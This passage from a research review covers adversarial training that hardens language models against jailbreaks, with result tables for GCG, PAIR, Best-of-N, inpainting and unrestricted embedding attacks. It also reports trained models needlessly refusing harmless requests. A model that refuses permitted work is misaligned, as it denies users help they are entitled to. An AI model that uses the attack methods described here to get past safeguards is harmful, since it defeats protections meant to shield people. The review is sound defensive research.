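L = ½ × [−ln p(refusal | altered request)] + ½ × [ln p(harmful answer | altered request)] + [−ln p(good answer | ordinary question)]

For the model that refuses to discuss soup, the first term makes "Sorry, I can't do that" more likely despite the attack, and the second makes the recipe less likely. The third trains the model on ordinary conversations, seven for every harmful request, to keep it helpful. Without it, a model could satisfy the first two terms by refusing everything.

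The second term needs a limit because a logarithm has no lower bound. Without one, training could keep reducing the loss by making the recipe ever less probable, even as the model got worse at everything else. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore stop rewarding reductions in this term past a cut-off. They report that models with extreme values of the term generally stopped answering harmless questions.

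Their other variant, CAPO, trains the model without ordinary conversations. It compares the model with a frozen copy of the original and aims to raise the odds of refusing over complying by a fixed factor. At the usual setting, the target odds under attack are e², or about 7.4, times the original model's odds without an attack. Because the target is finite, training doesn't keep pushing the model further from the original.

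### Results against text attacks

Xhonneux and colleagues tested the trained models on 40 HarmBench requests. The table gives success rates in percent before and after training, and the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered:

| Model and method | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 42.5 → 5 | 10 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 97.5 → 95 |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 87.5 → 17.5 | 65 → 0 | 90 → 77.5 | 100 → 100 |
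| Gemma 2B, CAT | 70 → 5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 | 100 → 100 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 25 → 5 | 12.5 → 2.5 | 40 → 40 | 97.5 → 65 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 25 → 0 | 12.5 → 0 | 40 → 0 | 97.5 → 90 |

Training on vectors that match no words thus made the models harder to attack with words. This gain came from the attack. When the researchers trained Gemma with CAPO but left out the attack, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points, or one request out of 40. A single large attack step per update worked about as well as ten.

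Protection against PAIR, which rewrites the whole request, was uneven. CAT hardly helped Mistral and did not help Phi-3. The sample is also small, so even 0 successes out of 40 is compatible with a true success rate of about 7%.

### Needless refusals

Xhonneux and colleagues wrote the harmless requests in the table's last column, such as "Tell me a story" and "Explain how to bake a chocolate cake", as commands, like HarmBench's harmful ones, because they had noticed that trained models reacted to the grammar. The model trained with R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and it answered only 42.5% of the harmless requests. CAT did better on most models, but the version of Phi-3 trained with it refused about a third of the requests.

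Common benchmarks can miss this problem because they usually test a model without its chat template, and the models learned to refuse in chat. When given 5,700 multiple-choice exam questions inside the template, R2D2's model refused 308 and the CAT version of Zephyr refused 217. The other trained models refused 20 or fewer.

CAT made Mistral and Gemma worse at conversation, although both still answered every harmless request. On MT-Bench, which scores conversation from 1 to 10, Mistral fell from 6.74 to 5.81 and Gemma from 5.76 to 4.64.

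A later rerun found much larger losses. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, trained six models with CAT. They ran each attack on 100 requests with five tries per request, and averaged over the tries. To measure quality, they had a judge model compare the answers to ordinary questions with those of an older OpenAI model, Davinci-003. The quality columns give the percentage of comparisons won:

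| Model | GCG success, before → after | Quality, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6 → 12.6 | 76.9 → 36.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6 → 7.4 | 91.0 → 15.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0 → 23.6 | 86.7 → 67.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2 → 3.4 | 86.0 → 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2 → 20.6 | 91.1 → 77.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8 → 18.0 | 64.0 → 41.8 |

Mistral lost the most quality and had the second-lowest GCG rate after training, so some of its apparent robustness may come from having become worse at answering anything. Fu and Wang loosened the cut-offs to preserve usefulness and trained fewer parts of each model, so their version of CAT differs from the original. Their rerun confirms that CAT takes little compute, since training took 13 to 17 minutes for each of the larger models.

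### Why training on vectors helps against text

Fu and Wang also tried to explain mathematically why the method works at all. They studied a simplified transformer that reads N worked examples of a regression problem and predicts the next answer. An attacker may alter the last M examples by up to ρ each. If the developer trains the model against embedding changes of size ε, its error R under attack satisfies

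R ≤ O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) × Σσᵢ⁴ / (σₘᵢₙ⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions, and σₘᵢₙ is the smallest. A larger ε increases the denominator and lowers the bound, even though the attacker never changes the embeddings. If σₘᵢₙ is 1, an ε of 0.5 lowers the first part of the bound by only 6%, while an ε of 2 divides it by 17.

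This result gives an upper limit on the error of a linear model that predicts numbers, so it makes the effect on chat models plausible but doesn't prove it. The formulas also suggest a drawback. For a given embedding matrix, a larger ε shrinks all of the trained model's predictions towards zero, which resembles a chat model that refuses everything.

The bound is smaller when the singular values are neither very large nor very small, so Fu and Wang added a penalty on their spread. Quality rose from 36.7% to 65.1% on Vicuna and from 15.8% to 29.1% on Mistral, but fell from 45.7% to 29.7% on Llama 3.1. They also cut the weight on the safety terms from 0.5 to 0.1 in this version, which alone might have restored some quality. Varying the penalty's strength made little difference, which also casts doubt on whether the penalty caused the gains.

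### Requests worded in a new way

CAT trains the model to refuse slightly distorted versions of the harmful requests in its training set. The same request in the past tense or in another language can lie far outside the limit ε. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), including CAT developers Günnemann and Schwinn, studied this gap in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. They tested CAT with an attack called inpainting, which uses a diffusion language model, a type of model that can fill in any missing part of a text. The attacker supplies the opening of a harmful answer, and the diffusion model writes requests that could naturally have led to it.

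Their remedy, distributional adversarial training (DAT), generates 1,000 such requests for each harmful behaviour, keeps the 16 most effective, and runs the embedding attack on those. They compared it with CAT and with MixAT, a 2025 method that combines embedding attacks with text attacks during training. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B on the 100 JailbreakBench requests. Best-of-N makes random changes to a request until one works, and the last column covers harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. All figures are percentages:

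| Training | GCG | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| CAT | 4 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| MixAT | 4 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Generated requests only | 20 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

CAT stops GCG and Best-of-N almost completely, but natural-sounding rewrites still succeed on 88 of 100 requests. Training on generated requests works well against the rewrites but poorly against GCG and Best-of-N, and only combining the two methods protects against both kinds of attack. The 32% attack success rate for DAT probably understates its vulnerability, because the same kind of generator produced both its training requests and the inpainting attack, and a different way of rewriting requests might succeed more often.

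*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the embedding attack unchanged but gives the hardest attacked examples more weight in training. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) simulates the removal of refusal features inside the model and trains it to refuse anyway.

### Vectors without a limit

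All the gains so far are against attacks written in text. The evidence that training also protects models against unrestricted vectors is poor. Xhonneux and colleagues ran the embedding attack on their own trained models without the limit used in training. The loss fell to zero on every model, below the level at which models begin their replies to all the harmful requests by agreeing. When the attack stayed within the limit, the trained models resisted it better than the originals did.

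They ran the unlimited version to check their method. Some defences appear to work only because they make a model's gradients useless to an attacker, and a model that can be jailbroken once the limit is removed evidently still has usable gradients. The check also shows that CAT makes the model safer only in a small region around each training request, which an attacker who holds the weights can leave.

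DAT limits the number of attack steps during training, but not the distance. Hu and colleagues tested the resulting models only with text attacks, so their results don't show whether removing the distance limit helps against vector attacks. Circuit breaking, which does not use adversarial training, did no better. Schwinn and colleagues broke both models hardened this way on every request within 2,000 iterations.

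Image classifiers are a discouraging precedent. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers have written more than 9,000 papers on adversarial examples over a decade, yet an attacker with a classifier's weights can still easily fool it using gradient descent.

### A test with a weakened attacker

Easley and Farquhar ran into this problem when they tested their defence, Latent Instruction Representation Alignment (LIRA). LIRA trains a model so that its internal representation of a disguised harmful request resembles that of a plain one, which it already refuses. A stronger version, AdLIRA, alternates between training the early layers to represent harmful requests in ways that get past the defence and training the middle layers to block them.

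When Easley and Farquhar attacked the request's embedding vectors without restrictions, the attack essentially always succeeded, whichever defence the model had. To compare the defences usefully, they weakened the attacker in two ways. They limited the share of each vector's numbers that the attacker could change, and they set to zero any gradient value smaller than a threshold (0.000002 for Gemma 2 9B), which prevented very fine adjustments. They describe both restrictions as reducing the amount of information the attacker can put into the vectors.

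The researchers rejected the obvious choice, a limit on how far the vectors could move, after comparing successful vectors with their starting points. The ratio of the lengths was very close to 1, and so was the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The attack had barely moved the vectors, so a limit loose enough to allow meaningful changes would have allowed the successful attacks too.

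However, cosine similarity changes very little over small distances. If two vectors of length 1 are a distance d apart, their similarity is 1 − d²/2. The 5% limit that Xhonneux and colleagues used for Llama 2 corresponds to a similarity of 0.99875, and a limit five times tighter corresponds to 0.99995. Both are "very close to 1", yet Xhonneux and colleagues could distinguish trained from untrained models with a limit of this size. A tight enough limit might have worked for Easley and Farquhar, although they don't report trying one.

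The table gives their results for Gemma 2 9B. Here the attacker could change every number in the vectors, but the threshold on slopes still applied. PEZ, the text attack, had ten tries per request. Gradient difference is a simpler defence that trains the model away from harmful answers while preserving harmless ones.

| Defence | Embedding attack | PEZ | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
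| Released model | 95.3% | 57.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient difference | 93.9% | 44.5% | 0.8% |
| Circuit breaking | 93.7% | 22.2% | 2.3% |
| LIRA | 75.0% | 19.0% | 0.8% |
| AdLIRA | 49.2% | 1.5% | 0.0% |

AdLIRA also did best on Llama 3.1 8B, where it cut the embedding attack's success rate from 93.8% to 28.1%. On the smaller Gemma 2 2B, it cut the rate from 86.9% to 9.6%, but accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by 5.9 points.

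Easley and Farquhar say the attacker in these tests has "full control" of the embedding space, which is misleading because the threshold still applied. A real attacker could get around the threshold by using the signed update, which ignores the size of a slope. The threshold could also favour a defence that shrinks slopes without making the model safer. Counting the slopes the threshold removed for each defence would show whether this happened.

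### What such a test can measure

A test that every model fails cannot be used to rank them. Even the weakened embedding attack is nearly such a test on Gemma 2 9B, where the first three rows differ by less than two points. PEZ separates the same three models clearly, with success rates from 57.1% down to 22.2%.

Restricting the attacker makes it possible to rank models, but the ranking then applies only to attackers under that restriction. Suppose one model resists any change smaller than 5% of a vector's length but fails when the attacker changes a few numbers by a lot, and another model does the reverse. The first would rank higher under a limit on the size of the change, and the second under a limit on how many numbers the attacker can change. Neither ranking would apply to an attacker running the model at home, who faces no limit. Easley and Farquhar also say that LIRA does not stop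 an attacker who can fine-tune the model.

Testing a defence at several attack strengths is more informative than reporting a single score. Easley and Farquhar vary the share of numbers the attacker controls, and find that AdLIRA blocks more attacks with all of them exposed than the other defences do with one in 32 exposed. Researchers could also vary the distance or the number of iterations.

Xhonneux and colleagues suggest testing models with the embedding attack instead of GCG because it takes less compute. They found a correlation of 0.99 between the two attacks' losses on versions of Gemma trained with CAPO. Their p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models, all from the same family and trained in the same way. The correlation might not hold for models with a different defence.

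If a thorough search with the unrestricted attack found no vectors that worked, a text of the same length would be very unlikely to work either, because vectors can reproduce any text. None of the models in these studies withstood the unrestricted attack. A model's failure is weak evidence that text attacks would succeed. The unrestricted attack drove the loss to zero on the CAT version of Llama 2, but GCG, a text attack, succeeded against it on 2 of 40 requests.
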